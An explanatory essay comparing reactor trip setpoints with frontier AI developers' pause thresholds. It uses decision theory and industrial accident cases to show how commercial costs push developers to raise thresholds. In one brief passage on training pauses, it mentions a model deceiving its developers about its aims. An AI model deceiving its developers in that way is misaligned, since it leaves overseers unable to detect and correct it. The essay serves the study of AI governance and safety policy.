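# The commercial cost of false alarms and the pressure to raise AI pause thresholds

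## Shutdown triggers and their two kinds of error

Nuclear reactors and chemical plants have protection systems that shut them down automatically. When a measurement such as pressure or temperature passes a preset value, called the setpoint, the system drops the control rods or closes the valves. Several companies that develop advanced AI have made comparable commitments in writing. They test their models for dangerous abilities and have promised to stop training a model, or to hold back its release, if the tests show more danger than their safeguards can handle. A needless stop is expensive for both plants and AI companies. Plant engineers have dealt with that expense for decades, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

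### Spurious trips and failures to trip

A shutdown system can fail to act when a shutdown is needed, or it can trigger an unnecessary one. Engineers call the second error a spurious trip. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines it as activation of the safety function without a demand from the process. The cause can be a broken component or a false demand. For example, reflected sunlight can set off a flame detector when there is no fire, or the detector can correctly register a flame from nearby welding that nobody needs to put out.

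A plant loses production during a spurious trip. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) also lists stress on components and new hazards while operators restore the system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns in its design guidance that operators who see too many false activations may lose confidence in the equipment and later disregard a valid signal. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, published by the trade site NukeWorker, has logged 774 sudden reactor shutdowns ("scrams") in the United States since 2011, 460 of them automatic. Over the last five years, the reactors took about eleven days on average to return to full power. The tally includes both needed and needless shutdowns, so it indicates how long a stop lasts but not how many were false.

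A made-up example shows why the two errors pull against each other. Suppose a pressure sensor reads 100 on average when the plant is safe and 130 on average when it is in danger. Noise scatters the readings around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The two curves overlap. A reading of 118 is high for a safe plant and low for a plant in danger, and it could come from either. Wherever the engineers put the setpoint, it cuts through both curves:

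| Setpoint | Chance that a safe plant trips | Chance that a plant in danger keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 115 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 120 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 125 | 0.6% | 30.9% |

Raising the setpoint from 115 to 125 removes nine-tenths of the spurious trips but also lets almost a third of the real dangers through. No row is better than another in both columns. This is the safety–availability tradeoff. With a given instrument, a more sensitive shutdown system misses fewer dangers but stops the plant needlessly more often.

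The table leaves out how often danger occurs, which matters a great deal to the people who have to respond to the alarms. When danger is rare, a sensible trigger will produce mostly false alarms. If the plant is in danger on one occasion in a hundred, for example, about seven in eight trips at a setpoint of 115 will be spurious, even though the sensor is right 93% of the time in either condition.

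Regulators make this trade in practice. In 1983 the owners of Westinghouse reactors asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to let them test their trip instruments less often and keep an instrument out of service for longer. According to the NRC's *Issue 112*, the change would make the trip system slightly less likely to be available when needed, but would also reduce the number of inadvertent trips. The agency accepted the owners' analysis, with limitations. Overall, though, reactor design deliberately favours unnecessary shutdowns over missed ones. The NRC describes reactor protection as leaning strongly towards the fail-safe side, so that a failed channel may shut down a healthy reactor. Many process plants follow the same principle. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* notes that a system that goes to its safe state whenever a part fails or the power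 drops will interrupt production more often.

### What reduces both errors at once

Moving the setpoint reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a better instrument or an independent measurement to confirm the first instrument's reading.

If a better instrument cuts the noise in the example from 10 to 5, the curves overlap less, and a setpoint of 115 gives each error a chance of about one in 740. Real plants benefit from precision in a slightly different way. Engineers start from the limit that their safety analysis assumes and place the setpoint below it, leaving a margin for possible errors in the reading. A less precise sensor needs a wider margin, which moves the setpoint closer to normal operation, where ordinary fluctuations can reach it. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard under which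 the estimate of random error must cover the true error with 95% probability at 95% confidence. Where engineers have too little data for such an estimate, they must use a bounding value and document their reasons for it.

Small technical choices can change this margin substantially. The NRC guide gives the example of a pressure transmitter whose vendor allows for drift of 0.25% of its span every six months, in a plant that recalibrates every 24 months. Adding the drift from the four periods gives 1%. Treating the four as independent random errors and taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.5%. The agency and the industry have debated which method is right, and the choice affects how much room the plant has before it trips.

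The other remedy is confirmation, where the rule for combining the measurements matters as much as their number. Suppose the example has a second sensor, equally good and with independent errors, and the setpoint stays at 115. If either sensor can trip the plant, the chance of missing a danger falls from 6.7% to 0.4%, but the chance of a spurious trip rises to 12.9%. If both must agree, the two figures are swapped. With three sensors and a rule that any two can trip the plant, both errors fall to about 1.3%. Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule: a system that trips when *k* of its *n* channels signal a trip can tolerate *n* − *k* channels that fail to respond and *k* − 1 that respond falsely. Two out of three is the smallest arrangement that tolerates one fault of each kind. These percentages assume independence. The IAEA cautions that redundant elements are not fully effective without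 it, and three sensors that share a design flaw can all be wrong at once.

### Thresholds for pausing AI

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or pauses. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. When METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in 2025, twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of the twelve are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the most capable level.

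The frameworks rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. For biological weapons, a developer might give novices access to the model and measure how much it helps them with a relevant task, or compare its answers to laboratory questions with those of experts. A few thresholds are numbers, like a setpoint. In the version of xAI's framework that METR examined, the company would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted queries about biology and chemistry on an internal benchmark. Most thresholds are descriptions that someone has to interpret. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for instance, applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats.

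The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two thresholds that work in sequence. The first is a capability that could enable extreme harm. Reaching it brings closer scrutiny and stronger safeguards but does not by itself stop training or deployment. The second concerns the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and it determines whether the developer may continue training or deploying the model. The pause threshold, the level of capability, risk or evidence at which a developer is supposed to pause, therefore depends on judgements about both the model and its safeguards.

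A false pause, like a spurious trip, happens when the feared danger was not there. A missed alarm is a failure to pause when the danger was real. A developer can make pauses rarer by raising the level of capability that counts as dangerous, or by keeping that level and raising its standard of evidence, which is how sure it must be that a model has crossed the line before pausing. Requiring two separate tests to agree before a pause applies the both-must-agree rule from the sensor example. It reduces false pauses but increases missed alarms, even though the written threshold has not changed.

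"Pause" can also mean three different things, and the frameworks attach them to different dangers.

A pause in training stops work on the model itself. METR gives two reasons for such a pause: thieves could steal a dangerous model from a developer with weak security, and some faults, such as a model deceiving its developers about its aims, may be detectable and correctable only during training. A pause in internal use stops the company's own staff and automated systems from using the model. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, required a governance body to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before large-scale internal deployment of models with certain AI research abilities. A pause in release keeps the model from customers and the public, mainly for fear of misuse. Meta's framework sets separate triggers for stopping release and development. At its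 "high" risk level Meta would not release the model, and at its "critical" level it would also stop development.

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. It did not count internal use separately, although recent rules mention it. California's Senate Bill 53 covers decisions to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to proceed with development, sale or use only if the risks are acceptable.

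The developer usually decides whether a model has reached the threshold. Under the OpenAI framework that METR examined, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on deployment, including whether to accept any remaining risk. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but leaves them to define the thresholds. Signatories to the European code also define their own risk tiers. All twelve frameworks include provisions for revising them, so a developer can also change the threshold.

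### Where the comparison with a reactor breaks down

AI developers measure something much further from the danger than reactor operators do. Pressure and temperature can themselves damage a reactor, and the IAEA still advises designers to measure plant conditions directly wherever practicable instead of inferring them. An AI evaluation measures a capability, and several uncertain steps lie between a capability and a catastrophe. Somebody must want to misuse the model, get past its safeguards and succeed at everything the model cannot do for them. Meta's framework accounts for these steps. If a model appears to enable a threat scenario, the company pauses development while it investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe.

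The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk". Developers base thresholds on them because the alternatives are worse. The amount of computation that went into a model is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it can flag harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. A limit on risk itself, like aviation's permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, would be the most direct choice, but developers lack the historical data to estimate that risk. The Forum also lists as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. In the terms of the sensor example, the curves for safe and dangerous models probably overlap heavily, and nobody has drawn either one. Reactor engineers who lack data must assume a bounding error, which widens the margin and lowers the setpoint.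 If AI developers followed that practice, the less they knew, the lower they would set their pause thresholds.

The other difference is that an AI developer often never learns whether a pause was needed. After a reactor trips, engineers can test the sensor that tripped it and compare it with its neighbours, and NRC staff review each event report when they compile their data on reactor scrams. Suppose an AI developer withholds a model for two months, strengthens the safeguards and then releases it, and nothing terrible happens. The outcome looks the same whether the safeguards prevented a disaster or the model was harmless from the start. Occasionally the developer does find out, for example by discovering a bug in the test that raised the alarm. A missed alarm is little easier to recognise, since it comes to light only if harm follows and investigators trace it back to the model.

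Nobody can calculate how often an AI pause threshold raises false alarms or misses real dangers. A company that believes its threshold is too sensitive cannot prove it from the record, and neither can a critic who believes it is too lax. But the revenue lost during a pause shows up in the accounts within weeks.

The owner of a reactor also loses money on every spurious trip and would presumably like fewer of them. But the eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the section of US federal regulations on reactor operating limits, requires the owner to choose a setting at which automatic action corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. If the reactor exceeds one anyway, it must shut down, and the owner may not restart it until the Commission agrees. A frontier developer similarly loses money on a false pause, while most of the harm from a missed alarm could fall on other people.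 The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a fixed safety standard could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. If the developer also chooses the pause threshold, it may have a reason to set it higher than everyone else would want.

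## How the cost of each error determines the threshold

How much higher a developer would set the threshold depends on how large a loss each error causes and who bears it. Statistical decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a simple way to calculate the increase.

Suppose a test suggests that a newly trained model could be dangerous, and the developer must decide whether to pause its release. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given everything the developer knows. Let *C* be the cost of a false pause and *L* the total loss to everyone hurt by a missed alarm. The developer bears a share *s* of *L*.

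If the company pauses and the danger was not there, it loses *C*. If it goes ahead and the danger was real, it loses *sL*. Assume for now that the other two outcomes cost nothing: releasing a safe model is ordinary business, and pausing a dangerous one averts the whole loss at negligible expense. The expected cost of pausing is then (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of going ahead is *p* × *sL*. Pausing is cheaper when

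*p* × *sL* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*C* + *sL*) > *C*, so the developer pauses when

***p* > *C* / (*C* + *sL*)**

Doctors have the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it from earlier work by Pauker and Kassirer. Under this rule, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *sL* and *H* with *C* gives the developer's threshold.

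We can also work backwards from a threshold to how bad the decision-maker considers each error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. A 20% risk means odds of one to four, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, a developer that pauses only when it is more than 50% sure of danger treats the two errors as equally bad, while one that waits until it is 95% sure treats an unnecessary pause as 19 times as bad as a missed danger.

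Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from those the rule prescribes, and few executives are likely to consult a formula before a release. Still, the formula shows that a developer has reason to raise its threshold when false pauses become more expensive, and to lower it when it would bear more of the damage from a missed alarm.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A missed alarm would cause $200 billion of damage, and the developer would bear 5% of it, or $10 billion. Pausing a release because of a false alarm would cost $2 billion directly, in idle equipment, wasted work and services that nobody provides during the pause. It would also cost the developer $8 billion in business lost to rivals.

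Someone weighing the costs to society as a whole would compare the $2 billion cost of pausing with the full $200 billion, which gives a threshold of 2/(2 + 200), or about 1%. A developer without rivals would compare the same $2 billion with its own $10 billion, which gives 2/(2 + 10), or 16.7%. With rivals, the developer's cost of pausing rises to $10 billion and its threshold to 10/(10 + 10), or 50%.

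Business lost to rivals raises the developer's threshold but has little effect on society's, because it is largely a transfer. A customer who switches pays another company and gets a similar service, so the rival's gain roughly cancels the developer's loss. Economists call the developer's loss a private cost and the net loss to everyone, including the developer, a social cost. Some of the $8 billion would be a social cost too, since switching takes effort and the second product may suit the customer less well. But even if a quarter of it were, society's threshold would rise only to about 2%.

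### How much an alarm should count

The probability *p* depends on the test result and on how common dangerous models are. Suppose that 2% of models at this stage are dangerous, and that the test raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The test raises an alarm for 18 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones, so 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 15.5%, are correct.

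At a 15.5% probability of danger, society would pause but the developer would not, although without rivals it would come close to pausing. After a clean result, the probability falls to about 0.2% and society would go ahead, so the test result determines what society should do. A developer with rivals would release the model whatever the result, so this decision alone gives it little reason to pay for a good test.

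When a danger is rare, even a test far more accurate than the plant sensor can produce mostly false alarms. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* considers a test that correctly clears 99.99% of uninfected donations. Even if there were about one attack a year, the test would raise 1,390 false alarms annually, against an expected 3.7 true ones. Whether it is worth using depends on how much it costs to check each alarm and how bad a missed attack would be.

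The costs also determine the best place for a setpoint. Take the plant sensor again, with its average readings of 100 in safety and 130 in danger, and keep the 2% chance of danger. The two curves are equally high at 115, and each point above that multiplies the odds of danger by about 1.35. The best setpoint is the reading at which the probability of danger just reaches the threshold:

| Whose costs count | Threshold for *p* | Best setpoint | False alarms when safe | Dangers missed |
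|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1% | 112.6 | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Developer without rivals | 16.7% | 122.6 | 1.2% | 23% |
| Developer with rivals | 50% | 128.0 | 0.3% | 42% |

All three decision-makers use the same sensor and interpret its readings the same way. The developer with rivals misses ten times as many dangers as society would accept, purely because of what each error costs it.

The same reasoning applies to the evidence a developer needs before it releases a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a regulator who considers an unsafe release one hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the same ratio as society's in the example. The regulator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe, producing harmful output in 1% of trials, or safe, producing it at half that rate. The regulator would need to see 915 trials without a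 single harmful output to justify release, or 92,097 if the unsafe rate were one in 10,000 and the safe rate still half of that. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

Kaur's formula requires fewer clean trials when it uses the developer's own costs. If the developer has no rivals, a missed alarm costs it five times as much as a false pause, and about 320 clean trials would be enough at the 1% rate. If it has rivals, the two errors cost it the same, and starting from even odds, it could release the model without any trials.

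### When a pause averts only part of the loss

The derivation assumed that pausing costs nothing when the danger is real and averts the whole loss. Both assumptions make pausing look better than it is. Suppose instead that the pause costs *C* either way and averts only half the loss. Pausing then costs *C* + *p* × 0.5*sL*, and going ahead still costs *p* × *sL*. The developer pauses when

***p* > *C* / (0.5*sL*)**

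Djulbegovic and colleagues give a formula of the same form for a treatment that removes only part of a patient's risk. In the example, society's threshold doubles to 2%, so society would still pause after an alarm. The threshold for a developer without rivals rises to 40%. For a developer with rivals, the formula gives 200%, which no probability can reach. That developer would go ahead even if it knew the danger was real, because pausing would cost it $10 billion and save it only $5 billion.

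*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI development, explains why a pause might avert only part of the danger. It separates the hazard of training a stronger model (step hazard) from the hazard of operating existing models (state hazard). A pause in training stops step hazard while it lasts but does not reduce state hazard. When training resumes, step hazard returns, and it is lower only if researchers have learned how to make the next model safer.

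The value of a pause depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a developer that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. This figure is illustrative, because Gan based the scenario on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A developer that used the pause only to serve more customers would learn nothing that made the next model safer.

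### Why the developer bears only part of the loss

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets would not cover the damages it owes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, considers which AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Trout concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while many of the startups might go bankrupt. The analysis uses finances from mid-2025, and a startup that has grown since then could pay more. In the example, a developer able to pay $10 billion would bear 5% of a $200 billion loss even if a court held it liable for the full amount.

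That calculation leaves out the future profits the owners would lose in a bankruptcy. Trout regards this omission as a serious flaw in simple models of judgment-proof firms. For a very valuable company, counting those profits could make *s* much larger than 5%. Trout thinks competition and other distortions matter at least as much as limited assets. One such distortion is the hope of a government rescue, which would also reduce the share of the loss a developer expects to bear.

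Many victims of a catastrophe would also have no dealings with the developer. Customers can stop buying a product after a bad experience, which gives the seller a reason to be careful beyond the threat of lawsuits. Someone who falls ill in an epidemic that terrorists started with a model's help can't put that pressure on the developer. Trout finds market discipline weakest for this kind of accident. Some of the damage to reputation would also fall on competitors, just as the Three Mile Island reactor accident hurt the whole nuclear industry.

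Harm from AI may also be hard to trace. An attacker could combine advice from several models with ordinary research, and investigators might never establish which model made the difference. If they could trace the damage to the developer only half the time, the expected share in the example would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The developer's threshold would then rise from 16.7% to 28.6% without rivals, and from 50% to 66.7% with them.

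Developers may accept more risk than humanity as a whole should, even when their own lives are in danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent in exchange for the benefits of very advanced AI. It argues that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

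### A certain cost and an invisible benefit

The formula gives equal weight to a dollar of expected harm and a dollar of lost revenue. They look very different to a company because the cost of a pause is certain and immediate, while the company never sees the disaster that a pause prevents.

In the example, 84.5% of alarms are false, so an executive who ignores an alarm will usually seem to have been right, and one who pauses will usually seem overcautious. Someone whose bonus or job depends on these visible results might reasonably give extra weight to the cost of pausing. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for such preferences by multiplying the harm of treatment by a factor that reflects how much the decision-maker minds it. Doubling the weight on the cost of pausing raises the thresholds to 28.6% and 66.7%, as halving *s* does.

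The company can also dispute *p* more easily than *C*, because it can estimate lost sales from recent orders, while the probability of a catastrophe depends on disputed assumptions about attackers, safeguards and the model. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many startups. A founder who underestimates *p* will pause less often even if the company's written threshold stays the same.

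### The case for a high threshold

A high threshold can still be the right choice for society. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Waiting for conclusive data could leave people exposed to serious harm, but acting too early could entrench measures that do not work. The report also notes that AI is already useful in healthcare, scientific research and education. A false alarm that delays a better model delays those benefits too, which harms the people who would have received them.

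Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument furthest. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI could cure disease and reverse ageing. If it raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would be better for people alive today than never launching it, unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about 97%. When Bostrom allows for a delay that makes the AI safer, a low initial risk still favours launching as soon as possible unless safety work is progressing exceptionally fast.

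That calculation counts only people who already exist and assumes an AI far more powerful than the next commercial release. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's results also support some pauses. Over a wide range of assumptions, the best course is to build the system quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years, before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study.

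For an ordinary model, the delayed benefits belong in society's *C*. In the example, society would be right to ignore an alarm with a 15.5% chance of being correct only if those benefits brought the cost of a false pause to at least about $37 billion. A few months without a major medical advance could cost that much. If customers can keep using last year's model, or a rival's, they lose only the improvement. Longer delays cost more. One policy that Gan models limits the risk of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise receive over five years.

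False alarms can also damage a developer's credibility, much as they can lead plant operators to disregard a valid signal. In the laboratory experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, warning sounds with 80% reliability helped participants detect road hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner when the errors were only in timing. The sounds did not help when the errors included false alarms. The frequency of hazards also differed between the two experiments, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference. Bostrom similarly worries that if a pause comes too early and people conclude that it was pointless, they may refuse to pause when it matters.

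The strength of this argument depends on how much trust a false pause destroys. Suppose a false pause makes the developer five percentage points more likely to ignore a real alarm about a later model, and that model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. With the same $200 billion at stake, the expected cost is $0.2 billion, which barely changes society's threshold. If the false pause makes the developer fifty points more likely to ignore the alarm and the later model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the expected cost is $20 billion and the threshold rises to about 10%.

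Experience with volcanoes suggests the public can be more forgiving than that. The authorities evacuated people around La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976–77, and the feared eruption did not follow. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that later assessments judged the evacuation justified, while failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari drew lasting criticism. It also reports that warnings lose credibility fastest when people take them as yes-or-no predictions, and that openness about uncertainty can help preserve trust. A developer could therefore protect its credibility without raising its threshold by describing a pause as a precaution against a 15% risk.

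If one developer pauses and a competitor with weaker safeguards takes the lead, the pause may avert very little harm, or even add to it. Bostrom warns that work could move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. If a pause costs $2 billion whether or not the danger is real, and averts all of the $200 billion loss, society's threshold is 1%. If a rival would recreate nine-tenths of the danger, the pause averts only a tenth of the loss and the threshold rises to 10%. If the pause averts less than 1% of the loss, it is never worth its cost to society.

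How much the rival gains depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. On those figures, a two- or three-month training pause would not give another country the lead, though a domestic competitor could be much closer.

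A developer that argues for a higher threshold because a rival is dangerous may be right, but it would also benefit from that argument if the rival were harmless. In the example, the developer loses $8 billion of business to the rival, however careful the rival is. Society has reason to accept a higher threshold only to the extent that the rival's model is dangerous too.

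## What other industries did when shutdowns were expensive

If this arithmetic describes real behaviour, we would expect companies that pay for needless stops to delay shutdowns or make their alarms less sensitive. Investigators found examples of both across three accidents, on an oil platform, in a self-driving car and on a drilling rig. Lost revenue was only one of the reasons, and on the drilling rig the stated reason was to let people sleep.

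### Piper Alpha, 1988

Occidental Petroleum's Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea supplied about a tenth of the UK's oil. On 6 July 1988, condensate (a liquid that separates from natural gas) leaked and exploded. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people and destroyed the platform. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the disaster sat for 180 days.

Occidental had already avoided one expensive stop that summer. Rae, who worked on the platform, told a National Academies workshop that the company usually shut it down for three to six weeks in summer to remove, test and recertify the safety valves. In 1988, Rae said, demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were too high for Occidental to consider stopping, so it tried to do the work while producing. This is one man's recollection, but it is the most direct evidence that money influenced the decision. Occidental thought its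 planning and controls were good enough to continue safely.

The platform was producing about 125,000 barrels a day, so a shutdown would have deferred the sale of 2.6 to 5.3 million barrels. The disaster deferred about 190 million, according to an estimate in Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout*. Counting only barrels, a shutdown was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by at least 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points. An operator that put the chance at one in a thousand would have kept producing, even though a disaster would have cost it a fortune. Counting the lives at stake would make the case for stopping much stronger.

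On the night of the Piper Alpha accident, the pump that returned condensate to the oil line stopped at about 21:45. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* notes that without such a pump, the platform and two others connected to it, Tartan and Claymore, would have had to shut down. The crew therefore had a commercial reason to start the standby pump quickly. But a restart was dangerous because a maintenance team had removed that pump's relief valve under a separate work permit, and Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, explain that the night shift did not know it was missing.

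After the explosion on Piper Alpha, the Tartan and Claymore platforms kept producing. Texaco's Tartan sent its oil to Claymore, which Occidental operated, and the combined flow joined Piper Alpha's oil in a pipeline to the Orkney Islands. The shutdown valve on Piper Alpha's export line apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from the other two platforms ran backwards into the fire. The burning oil heated the high-pressure gas lines until they burst, starting with the line from Tartan at about 22:20, twenty minutes after the explosion. Tartan began shutting down oil production at about 22:40, and Claymore at about 23:00.

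Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference. It would have had to happen very quickly, because they also think the platform was doomed once the first gas line burst.

According to BTW Media's summary of Cullen's findings, Claymore's manager knew there was a major emergency but kept producing while checking pipeline pressures and waiting for clearer authority to stop. Staff urged a shutdown. Cullen found that the manager should have stopped earlier, at the latest when the scale of the first gas-line rupture was clear. Tartan's staff did not at first realise that their production could affect the fire. The explosion had also cut communications between the platforms.

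A teaching text from Road Safety Education Victoria attributes Claymore's delay in shutting down to "company pressure to maintain production". The evidence for this is indirect. Claymore's manager could continue production without permission but waited for authority to stop, as we would expect if the company treated a needless shutdown as a serious mistake. But a manager who misunderstood the danger and could not reach Piper Alpha might also have waited. Texaco, which did not operate Piper Alpha, began stopping its platform about twenty minutes before Occidental began stopping Claymore, which does not fit a simple explanation that companies ignore harm to others.

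Another failure had no commercial motive. The crew routinely switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual when divers were in the water, because a pump that started unexpectedly could suck a diver towards its inlet. This had happened to a diver a few years earlier, who survived. After the explosion, smoke and fire kept anyone from reaching the pumps to start them. Cullen criticised the practice, which he said was peculiar to Piper Alpha and had continued despite a recommendation to change it (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

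The disaster also changed who oversaw safety. The UK energy department had supervised both production and safety, which Energy Voice says some saw as a conflict of interest. Cullen recommended giving responsibility for safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator. Regulations made in 1992 barred operators from running an offshore installation unless the HSE had accepted its safety case.

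### Uber's test car, 2018

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the driving system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also explains why the car did not brake.

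Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or changing the braking very abruptly. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take control during that second, but the car did not alert them when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could prevent the collision. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

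The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her previous movements at each switch. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. Because of the one-second wait, the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at about 39 mph.

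We estimate from the recorded speeds that, without the one-second wait, braking at the permitted maximum as soon as the software recognised the emergency would not have stopped the car in time, but would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had reached full force at once. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing only the wait would therefore have reduced the impact speed much less than removing both restrictions.

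Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. This is partly a safety concern, since a car that brakes hard for nothing can be hit from behind. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relays press reports of a more commercial motive. According to Timothy Lee of Ars Technica, cautious software makes rides uncomfortable, and Uber was rushing to offer rides to paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year. The link to this commercial deadline is plausible, but it comes from the journalist rather than from Uber.

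Action suppression raised the standard of evidence by requiring the software to keep detecting the danger for another second before it could act. Uber chose this rule itself, when the US had no federal safety regulations for testing automated driving systems. Uber benefited from a smoother ride, while other people on the road bore much of the added risk. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only soften a collision. It also restored Volvo's own emergency braking, which it had switched off during automated driving.

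### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers. In July, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified to a federal board of investigation that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited". Fire and gas detectors still sent their readings to a control panel, but the alarm sounded across the rig only if someone triggered it by hand. Williams said the setting was meant to keep false alarms from waking people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the setting was intentional and in line with accepted maritime practice.

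A general alarm wakes the crew and sends them to their emergency stations, but it does not by itself stop the drilling. A false one mainly disrupts the crew's own sleep and attention. People who hear many false alarms often respond more slowly, stop believing them or switch them off, which safety specialists call alarm fatigue. Letting people sleep also has some safety value, since tired workers make mistakes. The inhibited alarm did not cause the blowout, and Williams's testimony cannot establish whether an automatic alarm would have saved anyone.

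The right remedy depends on why a company avoided a shutdown or a crew disabled a safeguard. Compensation for lost production might have made Occidental more willing to shut Piper Alpha for the summer, but it would not have stopped false alarms from waking the crew of Deepwater Horizon or protected Piper Alpha's divers from the fire pumps. Better detectors could have reduced the false alarms on Deepwater Horizon. On Piper Alpha, a rule that put the pumps on manual only when divers were near the inlets would have left them on automatic most of the time.

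### How US reactors reduced needless trips

The strongest evidence that expensive shutdowns need not weaken protection comes from US nuclear power. A typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980, according to the industry's own performance figures, and fewer than two by 1990. NukeWorker has counted 460 automatic shutdowns (scrams) since 2011 across roughly a hundred reactors, or about one per reactor every three years. Meanwhile, the average reactor's output rose from about 56% of its maximum in 1980 to about 91% in 2010.

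Reactor owners had a strong financial reason to prevent scrams. A 1,000-megawatt reactor generates 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at an illustrative wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour, each day offline costs nearly $1 million in lost sales. As a rough check, the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has offered up to $4.5 million a week in cover for long outages, or about $640,000 a day. NukeWorker reports that reactors take an average of eleven days to return to full power. If a reactor produced nothing during that time, one scram would cost more than $10 million at $40 per megawatt-hour.

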